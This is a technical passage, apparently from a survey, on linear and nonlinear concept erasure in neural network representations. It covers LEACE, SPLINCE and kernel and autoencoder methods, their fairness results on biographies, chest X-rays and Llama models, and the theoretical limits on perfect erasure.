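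For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution. Their method, RLACE, alternates gradient steps for the decoder and for the matrix $P$. The orthogonal projections don't form a convex set, so RLACE searches the larger, convex set of symmetric matrices with a fixed trace and eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The user also has to choose $k$. The equivalence in *LEACE* makes this search unnecessary if guardedness is the goal, because a projection that keeps linear decoders from beating a constant prediction of the class labels under squared error also does so under every other convex loss.

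### Choosing the smallest edit

The condition $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ determines which directions the matrix must delete but not where it sends everything else. *LEACE* uses this freedom to minimise the mean squared change to the states, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(X) - X \rVert^2$. The solution has an exact formula,

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the states, and $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ is a whitening matrix. The superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse if the states vary in every direction.

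1. Subtract the mean state and multiply by $W$. The whitened states vary equally in all directions, and their entries are uncorrelated.
2. Apply $\Pi$, the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. This isolates the part of the whitened state that covaries with the label.
3. Undo the whitening with $W^{+}$ and subtract the result from the original state.

The same formula minimises the change to the state for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, so a user doesn't have to decide in advance which directions of the state matter most.

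For a property with two values the formula simplifies, provided $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,\delta.$$

The vector $w$ is proportional to the weights of a least-squares probe, so LEACE measures the property along $w$ and subtracts it along $\delta$. Deleting a probe's direction uses $w$ for both steps, and deleting the difference of means uses $\delta$ for both.

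In the earlier example $x = (s + n,\, n)$, with a signal $s = \pm 1$ and independent noise $n$ of variance 1, LEACE subtracts only the signal, $(s, 0)$, and returns $(n, n)$. The orthogonal projection that deletes $(1, 0)$ also removes the noise from the first coordinate and returns $(0, n)$.

Any matrix that sends $(1, 0)$ to zero turns this state into $(\alpha n,\, \beta n)$ for some numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean squared change is

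$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s + n - \alpha n)^2 + (n - \beta n)^2\right] = 1 + (1 - \alpha)^2 + (1 - \beta)^2.$$

The 1 comes from removing $s$, so no choice avoids it. LEACE has $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and changes the state by exactly 1. The orthogonal projection has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ and changes the state by 2, because it also removes the noise in the first entry. LEACE can restore that noise because the second entry still holds a copy. *LEACE* includes the same example with the entries swapped and the noise limited to $\pm 1$.

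Both edits move each state along $(1, 0)$. The orthogonal projection moves it to the vertical axis, where the first entry is zero, and LEACE moves it to the diagonal, where the two entries are equal. LEACE's projection is called oblique because it doesn't move states at a right angle to the line they land on. Earlier work preferred orthogonal projection because it finds the nearest point on a given line, but guardedness doesn't require a particular line. When entries of the state are correlated, as they usually are in a network, a slanted line can lie closer to the data.

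Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique projection can lengthen a state. For example, with $s = -1$ and $n = 1$, the state $(0, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. If this causes trouble, a user can take a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and the orthogonal one. The average still sends $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero, so it keeps the guarantee and gains stability, though the edited states stay less close to the originals.

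LEACE needs labels only to estimate the averages and covariances, and can then be applied to unlabelled states. *LEACE* also describes Oracle LEACE, which makes an even smaller edit when the label of every state is known. It shifts each class so that its average matches the overall average.

### Gender in biographies

The main fairness experiment in *LEACE* (2023) used short biographies labeled by gender and profession. The researchers represented each biography by BERT's last-layer hidden state at the marker token that opens the text. They tried to erase gender from these states with each method, then trained new logistic regression classifiers to predict it. Only LEACE reduced the classifiers to chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE also ran about 100 times faster than RLACE.

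The erasure reduced the accuracy of profession predictions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The researchers measured bias in each profession as the share of women whose profession the classifier identified correctly, minus the same share for men. The root mean square of this gap across all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in a profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

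Refitting the profession classifier on the erased states undid most of the fairness gain. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, four fifths of its original size. The smaller gap of 0.084 was therefore specific to one classifier. Linear guardedness doesn't rule out the larger gap, because it equalises the average scores of all the women and all the men, whereas the gap compares women and men in the same profession.

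### New data and different labels

The proof applies to exact averages, but in practice an eraser estimates them from a sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for image embeddings, the final hidden states of models that process pictures, in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs, using four models and 85 pairs of attributes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the attribute higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance.

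A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5 in every case, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and nonlinear probes, which the guarantee doesn't cover, reached 0.863 to 0.903. For a strong attribute, according to a calculation by He and colleagues, the squared difference between class averages that remains on new data scales with $d/n$, the number of entries in the state divided by the number of examples. More examples reduce this difference, but training a new probe on the fitting data can't detect it. If the new data come from a different source, such as emails instead of biographies, the class averages may differ for reasons unrelated to sample size, and nothing guarantees even approximate erasure.

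The guarantee also covers only the labels that the user supplies. With a coarse label such as "medical profession or not", LEACE makes the two groups' averages equal, but nurses and surgeons can still have different averages within the medical group. Random labelling errors do less harm than systematic ones. If an annotator swaps a two-valued label with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the state, the covariance shrinks by the factor $1 - 2\epsilon$ but keeps its direction, and the eraser depends only on that direction. If annotators instead judge gender by pronouns and mislabel biographies that have none, the covariance can change direction, which leaves part of the true difference in place.

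### Attributes that stay readable within each class

The refitted profession classifier is one case of a more general problem. Suppose 90% of the women in a collection are nurses and 10% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men, and that a linear score computed from the states separates nurses from surgeons by 2 points within each gender.

| Group | Share of its gender | Score with no gender difference | Score under linear guardedness |
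|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 90% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Female surgeons | 10% | 0 | −1.6 |
| Male nurses | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Male surgeons | 90% | 0 | 0 |

If the score depended only on profession, women would average 1.8 and men 0.2, because more of the women are nurses. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. To keep the 2 points between professions, women's scores must therefore be 1.6 points lower than those of men in the same profession. Anyone who knows the profession can then read gender from the score. The score also separates the professions less well, since female nurses and male surgeons, the two largest groups, are now only 0.4 points apart.

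He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Let $Y$ be a two-valued task label, such as the profession, and $Z$ a two-valued attribute. The total covariance between state and attribute splits into parts within and between the task classes:

$$\Sigma_{XZ} = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Here $q$ is the share of examples with $Y = 1$. For task class $y$, $c_y$ is the covariance between state and attribute within the class, $\rho_y$ is the share of the class with the attribute, and $\mu_y$ is its average state. Guardedness sets the left side to zero. If the attribute is more common in one class ($\rho_1 \ne \rho_0$) and the classes still have different average states ($\mu_1 \ne \mu_0$), the last term isn't zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ can't both be zero. A linear decoder can then read the attribute within at least one class. This is called conditional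 leakage.

A stronger eraser would not help. Suppose it made the edited state statistically independent of the attribute, so that no decoder could recover the attribute from the state alone. If the state still carried information about a task associated with the attribute, a decoder that was also given the task label could still partly predict the attribute.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The embeddings come from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. All values in the table are AUROCs on patients whose data were not used to fit the eraser or the probes. The last column is for a modified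 eraser, described below.

| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

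After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, even though these embeddings would have passed the usual checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new patients, the best probe scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable by guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone.

Most of that 0.771 comes from nonlinear decoding, which LEACE is not designed to prevent. The linear figure of 0.606 is a fairer test of the theorem, though some of it is sampling error. When He and colleagues removed that error by fitting the eraser on the same embeddings they then attacked, the linear probe reached 0.564 for one diagnosis and 0.530 for the other. The leak that the theorem predicts is present in this dataset, but it is small.

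The erasure damaged the linear diagnosis more, lowering its score from 0.907 to 0.731. Almost three quarters of the loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one, as in the nurse and surgeon example. Collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without one before the erasure, and harder to detect afterwards.

The modified eraser, task-conditional LEACE, uses the same formula but replaces $\Sigma_{XZ}$ with the covariances within the classes, $c_0$ and $c_1$. It deletes at most two directions and leaves the attribute as predictable as it is from the task label. On the X-rays, it recovered about three quarters of the lost diagnostic performance with nearly the same leakage within each diagnosis. However, it no longer guards the attribute across the embeddings as a whole, so someone who has only the embeddings can predict the tube more easily. This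 matters little if recipients will learn the diagnosis anyway. Only the original LEACE provides equal average scores for two groups.

The medical result depends on a single pair of labels, and only 34 images in each test set show a tube without a collapsed lung. In the face photographs, most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated. The modified eraser helped mainly in the most strongly associated third of pairs, and its advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

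Editing with the true labels can even increase conditional leakage. He and colleagues tested a method that regresses the embeddings on the attribute and subtracts the fitted part, the same calculation as Oracle LEACE. On the X-rays, it raised the nonlinear probe's AUROC within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited embeddings, depending on the model. The edit shifts the embedding of every image with a tube by the full difference between the two groups, although much of that difference reflects the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this shift is too large and reveals which images had a tube.

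### Preserving the covariance with a task

LEACE minimises the change to the states without regard to what anyone will use them for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), must delete the covariance with the attribute and leave the covariance with a task label $Y$ exactly as it was:

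$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE again takes the one that changes the states least,

$$P = W^{+}\,V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\,U^\top\, W.$$

The columns of $U$ span everything perpendicular to $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The columns of $V$ span $W\Sigma_{XY}$ and everything perpendicular to both $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ and $W\Sigma_{XY}$. A solution exists only if the attribute and the task share no direction, since a matrix can't both delete a direction and preserve it.

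In the example $x = (s+n,\, n)$, suppose the task is to predict $y = s + n$. The covariance between $x$ and $y$ is $(2, 1)$. LEACE returns $(n, n)$, whose covariance with $y$ is only $(1, 1)$. SPLINCE must send $(1,0)$ to zero and leave $(2,1)$ unchanged. Only one matrix does both, and applying it to $x$ gives $(2n, n)$. This restores the covariance to $(2,1)$ by doubling the noise in the first entry to make up for the missing signal, but $(2n, n)$ contains no more information about $y$ than $(n, n)$ does.

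Whether preserving covariance helps depends on what reads the edited state. Holstege and colleagues prove that if a linear model is refitted on the edited states without regularisation, LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE all lead to the same predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. The three methods delete the same directions, so their outputs differ only by an invertible linear map, which refitting compensates for. The choice of method matters only when the reader stays fixed or is trained with a penalty on large weights. Preserving covariance can also increase the error of a fixed reader. In the example, one that takes the first entry as its estimate of $y$ has a mean squared error of 1 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE.

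SPLINCE can't prevent conditional leakage for the same reason. It preserves the difference between the task classes by design, so by the formula above, some covariance with an associated attribute must remain within the classes. On the X-rays, linear probes retrained after SPLINCE gave results within 0.009 of those retrained after LEACE.

The best evidence for SPLINCE comes from language models, whose later components stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models on prompts about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession has one score for how male it is by stereotype (high for a plumber) and another for how male it is by definition (high for a waiter, low for a waitress). They wanted to remove the influence of the stereotype score and keep that of the definition score.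 For each score, the table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of "he" against "she", so 1 means no influence.

| Model | Influence | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Definition | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Definition | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
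| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Definition | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminate the influence of stereotypes. LEACE preserves more of the factual influence than SAL, which shows the practical advantage of an oblique projection. SPLINCE preserves more still, but in the two Llama 2 models it raises the factual factor to more than 50% above its original value, which resembles the doubled noise in the example. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving covariance helps and that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

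The evidence is mixed for retrained classifiers. Holstege and colleagues found that SPLINCE beat LEACE at removing gender from biographies of professors when gender and profession were strongly associated and the new classifier was regularised. The difference disappeared as they weakened the regularisation. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared the methods at settings where linear probes could recover little of the attribute. They report worst-group accuracy, the lowest task accuracy for any combination of task label and attribute. Their first dataset, Waterbirds, consists of photographs in which the type of bird is strongly associated with the background.

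| Edit | Waterbirds | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.54% | 78.77% |
| INLP | 27.88% | 59.47% |
| RLACE | 14.55% | 59.53% |
| LEACE | 13.71% | 59.47% |
| SPLINCE | 13.71% | 58.98% |

SPLINCE did no better than LEACE here, as one would expect if the task classifier was free to adapt. All four methods greatly reduced worst-group accuracy, but on two other text datasets the same edits changed it little or raised it.

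The damage also depends on how the states are arranged before the erasure. Pont and Garth trained a transformation that reduces the overlap between task and attribute, then applied LEACE. Worst-group accuracy was then 74.45% on Waterbirds and 81.61% on the biographies, with linear leakage still under their 10% limit. This approach replaces LEACE's small, exact edit with a learned one that may change the states a great deal. It is therefore less suitable for testing what a fixed network uses, but may still suit a developer who only needs a fairer classifier.

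## Removing a property from every decoder, and what must be lost

Linear guardedness only requires the classes to have the same average hidden state, so a property can still be readable from other differences between them, such as their spread. Suppose a hidden state has a single entry $x$, normally distributed with mean 0. Its standard deviation is 1 if the subject of a sentence is singular and 3 if it is plural, and both are equally common. Both classes have the same mean, so the state is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. But plural states tend to lie farther from 0. A decoder that predicts "plural" whenever $|x| > 1.57$, where the two density curves cross, is right for 60% of the plural sentences and 88% of the singular ones, or about 74% overall.

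The later layers of a network can make the same comparison. Some MLPs consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs of two such units, one receiving $x$ and the other $-x$, add up to $|x|$. This sum averages about 0.8 for singular subjects and 2.4 for plural ones, so a linear probe can read the property in the next layer. Even if no linear decoder can read a property at one layer, the rest of the network may still be able to recover it.

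### Leaks through a second classifier

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines what happens when a developer erases gender from hidden states and then trains a linear classifier on them for another task. Someone who sees only the classifier's answers might still be able to infer gender, because picking the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. Earlier work, including the papers on INLP and amnesic probing, had implied that this couldn't happen with a linear classifier.

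Their counterexample has the same layout as the agreement example, in which the "yes" states are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the "no" states are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A linear classifier with four classes uses these four states as its weight vectors, so the class whose weights match the state gets the highest score. Each of the four scores has the same average for "yes" and "no", as guardedness requires. But the winning class identifies the state, so a second linear classifier can read agreement without error if it receives the winning class as four entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any arrangement in which linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the property. The class predicted by some linear classifier with enough classes then reveals the property almost completely.

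A classifier with only two answers is safer. If it says "yes" whenever a linear score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier given only this answer can repeat it, reverse it or ignore it, and a threshold on the original state can do the same. Ravfogel and colleagues use this to prove that if every thresholded linear decoder gains less than $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal{V}$-information from the states, the yes-or-no answers also reveal less than $\varepsilon$.

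Equal class averages don't satisfy that condition. In the example with the two normal distributions, $x$ exceeds 1.57 in 30% of plural sentences and 6% of singular ones, so the two groups pass a linear threshold at different rates even though the state is linearly guarded. A developer who relies on LEACE to make yes-or-no decisions independent of gender has to check those decisions separately.

To test the theory, Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to erase gender from BERT's states for short biographies, until linear decoders scored at most two percentage points above the majority baseline. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions then revealed little about gender, but classifiers with four to eight classes, trained solely to reveal gender, revealed nearly all of it. An ordinary profession classifier is not trained to do this, so the result describes a worst case. Still, it shows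 that erasing a property from a language model's last layer does not guarantee that the property stays out of the output, contrary to a common argument that it must because the output layer is linear. The layer scores thousands of possible tokens, and choosing among them is not a linear operation.

### Erasing in a larger feature space

One way to stop a nonlinear decoder is to compute the features it would use and apply a linear eraser to them. In the example with two standard deviations, the feature $x^2$ averages 1 for singular subjects and 9 for plural ones. If an edit makes the class averages of both $x$ and $x^2$ equal, no decoder that adds up multiples of $x$ and $x^2$ can do better than a constant guess.

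In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to much larger sets of features. They used kernels, functions that return the dot product of two feature vectors without listing the features. For states with two entries, the kernel $(\gamma\, x \cdot y + \alpha)^2$ corresponds to six features, and the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2)$ corresponds to infinitely many. They rewrote the game behind RLACE, in which a decoder is trained against a projection, so that it depends on the states only through a kernel. Computing this exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples and is impractical beyond a few hundred, so they approximated the full set of features with a short list and deleted one direction from that.

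After linear erasure, kernel-based decoders still recovered gender from GloVe and BERT representations with over 99% accuracy. Kernel erasure stopped decoders that used the same kernel, but decoders that used a different kernel could still recover it. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that exhaustively erasing a nonlinearly encoded property remains an open problem.

Protection against decoders that use one set of features may not extend to decoders that use another. For example, suppose $x$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ for singular subjects. For plural subjects, it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise equally likely to be $+2$ or $-2$. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so no decoder based on $x$ and $x^2$ beats a constant guess. But $x^4 - 4x^2$ is $-3$ for every singular state and 0 for every plural one, so a decoder that can use fourth powers can separate the classes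 perfectly.

A Gaussian kernel should avoid this problem in principle. If the two classes of states had the same average features under it, their distributions would be identical and no decoder could separate them. But the method edits approximate features rather than the states themselves, and the edited features may not belong to any possible state. With the features $(x, x^2)$, the state $x = 2$ becomes $(2, 4)$. An edit might change this to $(2, 5)$, but no number has those features. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a separate network to turn each original state into one whose features are close to the edited ones, and this approximation introduces further error.

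### How much of the state can survive

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, start from the goal instead of a particular family of decoders. From here on, let $A$ be the property, $X$ the original state and $X'$ the output of the edit. Erasure is perfect if

$$I(X'; A) = 0,$$

which means that the output is statistically independent of the property. The definition doesn't limit what else is lost, so they measure what remains by $I(X'; X)$, the information that the output carries about the original state, and derive an upper limit for it:

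$$I(X';X) = I(X';X,A) = I(X';A) + I(X';X \mid A) = I(X';X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A).$$

The first equality holds because the edit receives only the state, so the property affects the output only through the state. The second is the chain rule for mutual information. Perfect erasure makes the term $I(X';A)$ zero. The inequality holds because $X'$ can't remove more uncertainty about $X$ than remains once $A$ is known.

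The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible states and property values, that there are more states than values, and that no state occurs with two different values. The last assumption means that the state $X$ determines the property $A$, so $H(X \mid A) = H(X) - H(A)$. Perfect erasure therefore loses at least as much information as the entropy of the property, $H(A)$. If the state only partly determines the property, the same derivation gives a minimum loss of $I(X;A)$.

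For example, there might be eight equally likely states, one for each combination of the subject's number (singular or plural), the tense (past or present) and whether the subject is alive. The state holds three bits, one of which is the subject's number, so at most two can remain after number is removed. An edit can keep both by giving the same output for any two states that differ only in the subject's number. The output then has four equally likely values, which identify the tense and whether the subject is alive.

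The limit concerns only the number of bits kept, regardless of their use. Another edit keeps the entry for "alive" and replaces the other two with a single entry, which is 1 for plural past or singular present and 0 otherwise. Its output is also independent of number and holds two bits about the state. But anyone who doesn't know the number can't learn the tense from it. So a perfect eraser can preserve as much information as possible and still make a task impossible.

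Developers who can accept some leakage need to know how much additional information it buys. The erasure funnel, a concept that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues take from research on privacy, gives the smallest leakage of any edit that preserves at least $u$ bits about the state,

$$\epsilon(u) = \inf \{\, I(X';A) : I(X';X) \ge u \,\}.$$

It lies between two straight-line bounds:

$$\max\{0,\; u - H(X \mid A)\} \;\le\; \epsilon(u) \;\le\; \frac{u\, I(A;X)}{H(X)}.$$

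Keeping the term $I(X';A)$ in the derivation above gives the lower bound. A crude edit achieves the upper bound by outputting the whole state with probability $u/H(X)$ and a blank otherwise. This preserves information about the property and about everything else in the same proportion.

In the example with eight states, preserving two bits this way leaks two thirds of a bit about number, while the best edit leaks nothing. An edit can preserve more than two bits by always outputting the two-bit code and adding the number in some fraction of cases. This achieves the lower bound exactly, with each extra tenth of a bit about the state revealing a tenth of a bit about number.

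An edit preserves the full $H(X \mid A)$ bits only if its output and the property together determine the original state. If the edit uses no randomness, the states in each group, meaning those that share a value of the property, must match one-to-one with the states in every other group, and matched states must be equally likely within their groups. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write that the limit can't be reached when the groups' distributions don't match in this way, but a randomised edit can reach it.

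Suppose six of the eight states are plural and two are singular. The edit gives each plural state its own code. The two singular states split these six codes, three each, and the edit picks at random among a state's three codes each time. Both groups use all six codes equally often, so number cannot be inferred from the code, but the code and the number together identify the state. The edit preserves exactly $H(X \mid A)$, or about 2.19 bits. Splitting the codes more finely extends this construction to any finite set of states in which each state belongs to one group.

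Such constructions require the probability of every state in every group, which is known only for artificial data. On artificial states with three entries, the perfect erasure function in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* leaked nothing and reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. INLP and LEACE preserved a lot of information but leaked the property, while two earlier nonlinear methods erased the property but also removed much of the other information. For GloVe vectors and text embeddings from OpenAI, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate the distributions from samples. Their method still leaked less than the others, but the proof of perfect erasure doesn't cover estimated distributions.

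### The cost of correlation with a task

A further loss occurs if the property is correlated with something that a classifier has to predict. Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019 that it depends only on the base rates, the shares of each group for which the correct answer is "yes". Let these be $p_0$ and $p_1$, and let $d = |p_0 - p_1|$. A prediction $\hat{Y}$ that is independent of the group must say "yes" at the same rate $q$ in both. Its error rate in group $a$ is at least the difference between how often it says "yes" and how often "yes" is correct, so

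$$P(\hat{Y} \ne Y \mid A = a) \ge |q - p_a|,$$

$$|q - p_0| + |q - p_1| \ge |p_0 - p_1| = d.$$

The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least $d$. Anything computed from a perfectly erased state is independent of the property, so the bound holds for every perfect eraser and every classifier trained on its output.

In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, the base rates are 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, so $d = 0.8$. A classifier could label 90% of each group as nurses and make no mistakes about the women, but it would mislabel at least 80% of the men. It could instead label half of each group as nurses and mislabel 40% of both. If the groups are equally large, its overall accuracy can't exceed 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, even if the original biographies state everyone's profession. When the base rates are equal, $d$ is zero and the bound doesn't imply any loss of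 accuracy.

Approximate independence lowers this minimum error only slightly. If the rates of "yes" differ by $g$ between the groups, then by the same argument the error rates add up to at least $d - g$. Ravfogel and colleagues also considered guardedness in terms of accuracy. They showed that if the two groups are equally common and no linear decoder predicts the group more than $\varepsilon$ better than guessing, the rates of "yes" from any linear yes-or-no classifier differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and the base rates above, a linear classifier's error rates would still add up to at least 0.76. An eraser that keeps linear decoders from predicting the group much better than guessing therefore forces almost as much error on linear classifiers as exact independence would, even if nonlinear decoders can still recover the property.

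### Whether anyone can find such an edit

These limits bound how good an edit can be, but they don't show how to find one. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable procedure can hide a property from all nonlinear decoders without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. It argues that erasing a property is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that in the worst case a state could hold the property in encrypted form.

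Suppose part of a state is an encrypted message that contains both gender and profession. An editor without the key can't remove gender and keep profession, so the only safe option is to delete the whole message. An editor who knows how the message was produced can go back to that step and leave gender out, which is why the conjecture makes an exception for a known process.

In this example, whether gender needs to be erased depends on who might try to decode the state. If nobody has the key, no feasible decoder can read gender, so there is no practical need to erase it. The difficulty arises when a decoder may have information that the editor lacks. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce anything like encryption, because a network gains nothing from storing a property in a form that its own later layers can't read. The conjecture is about the worst case, and *LEACE* does not prove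 it.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, approach the problem from the opposite direction and prove which conditions are sufficient. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a state into a code and a decoder tries to rebuild the state from it. Their decoder also receives the true value of the property. The encoder can therefore omit the property without making the reconstruction worse. With $X' = e(X)$ for the code and $\hat{X} = d(X', A)$ for the reconstruction, training minimises

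$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(X', A).$$

The second term is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel-based measure of dependence. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, its exact value is zero only if the code and the property are independent.

The theorem rests on a model of where states come from. A function $f$ combines the property with everything else, $U$, to produce the state, $X = f(U, A)$. Simai and colleagues make three assumptions:

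- $U$ and $A$ are independent.
- The function $f$ is injective, which means that two different combinations of $U$ and $A$ never produce the same state.
- Reconstruction is perfect, and the code is independent of the property across the whole population rather than just in a sample.

It follows that

$$I(X'; X) = H(X \mid A) = H(U),$$

so the code reveals nothing about the property and preserves as much as any perfect eraser can. The proof needs little beyond the earlier derivation. Perfect reconstruction means that the code and the property together determine the state, which is precisely the condition for reaching the limit. The assumptions about $f$ and $U$ also ensure that a suitable code exists. Within each group, the states are a relabelled copy of $U$, and $U$ has the same distribution in every group, so the groups match one-to-one.

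The theorem doesn't refute the conjecture. Suppose $f$ encrypts $U$ and $A$ together with a fixed key. Every assumption about $f$ and $U$ holds, and $U$ would be a perfect code, but an encoder without the key can't feasibly compute it. Simai and colleagues say that their guarantee applies to codes that satisfy the conditions, and that they don't guarantee training will find one.

The conditions also don't guarantee that the surviving information is useful. The eight-state edit that hid the tense satisfies them, because a decoder that receives the number can work out the tense. To rule out such codes, Simai and colleagues also assume that no rearrangement of the values of $U$ leaves its distribution unchanged. This assumption fails if past and present tense are equally common and tense is independent of the rest of $U$, because swapping the two tenses then leaves the distribution unchanged.

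### How close the autoencoder comes

The assumption of independent factors is false for most of the data that motivate erasure. In the biographies, gender is correlated with profession, so it can't be independent of $U$ if $U$ includes profession. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on artificial states generated from three numbers and a property with four values, gradually increasing the dependence between the property and one of the numbers. Nonlinear probes on the code continued to predict the property with about 25% accuracy, the same as guessing. The other two numbers remained almost perfectly readable, but the correlated one became harder to recover as the dependence grew. This agrees with the base-rate bound, since an edit can remove a property completely only by also removing information about whatever is correlated with it.

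For real language models, the main comparison is with Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026). Like the autoencoder, it uses HSIC to reduce dependence on the property. But the autoencoder preserves information through reconstruction, whereas Obliviator uses HSIC for this too, by keeping the code's dependence on the original state high. HSIC is less suitable for preserving information because rescaling a code changes its HSIC value but loses no information, so a higher value needn't mean that more of the state survives.

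The table gives approximate profession accuracies on the biographies at the same level of gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover a version that uses profession labels during erasure and one that doesn't. The autoencoder never uses profession labels. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time.

| States from | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
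|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

A probe on BERT's unedited states predicts profession with 80.5% accuracy. Removing nearly all gender information lowered that accuracy by about 6 points with the autoencoder and by about 20 points or more with Obliviator. In LLaMA, gender could still be predicted well above the baseline. These figures come from the autoencoder's developers, who report the best of five training runs for each eraser, as the evaluation of Obliviator did. Even so, the figures show that much of the damage done by earlier nonlinear erasers was avoidable.

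The evidence suggests that the autoencoder does not quite remove the property from every decoder. On a dataset of tweets labelled by dialect, where guessing scores 50.1%, one kind of nonlinear network recovered the label with 52.9% accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar codes, reached 57.3%. As with kernels, how much seems to remain depends on the decoder.

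Simai and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which doesn't rely on a decoder. It computes HSIC, a measure of dependence, between codes and labels, then shuffles the labels many times to see how large the value gets by chance. With a threshold of 5%, the test should report dependence in about one sample in 20 even when there is none. It found dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With samples of 5,000, it found dependence in 13 of 20 from one set of tweets and 10 of 20 from a second set. On unedited BERT states it found dependence every time, even with 1,000 tweets. The codes still depend on the property, but so weakly that detecting this takes thousands of examples.

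This matters because the guarantee assumes exact independence. Simai and colleagues extend part of their theory to imperfect training, proving that a small reconstruction error means only a small error in recovering $U$, as long as the step from state to $U$ is stable. They do not prove a corresponding limit on how much a decoder can learn when independence is only approximate.

### Running a network on the erased code

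LEACE returns a vector with the same length and coordinates as the original state, so the next layer can process it directly. The autoencoder's code is a list of 512 numbers in its own coordinates, and the network's remaining layers have no weights for processing it. This doesn't matter to a developer who trains a new classifier on the codes, but anyone who wants to keep running the original network must first turn the code back into a state.

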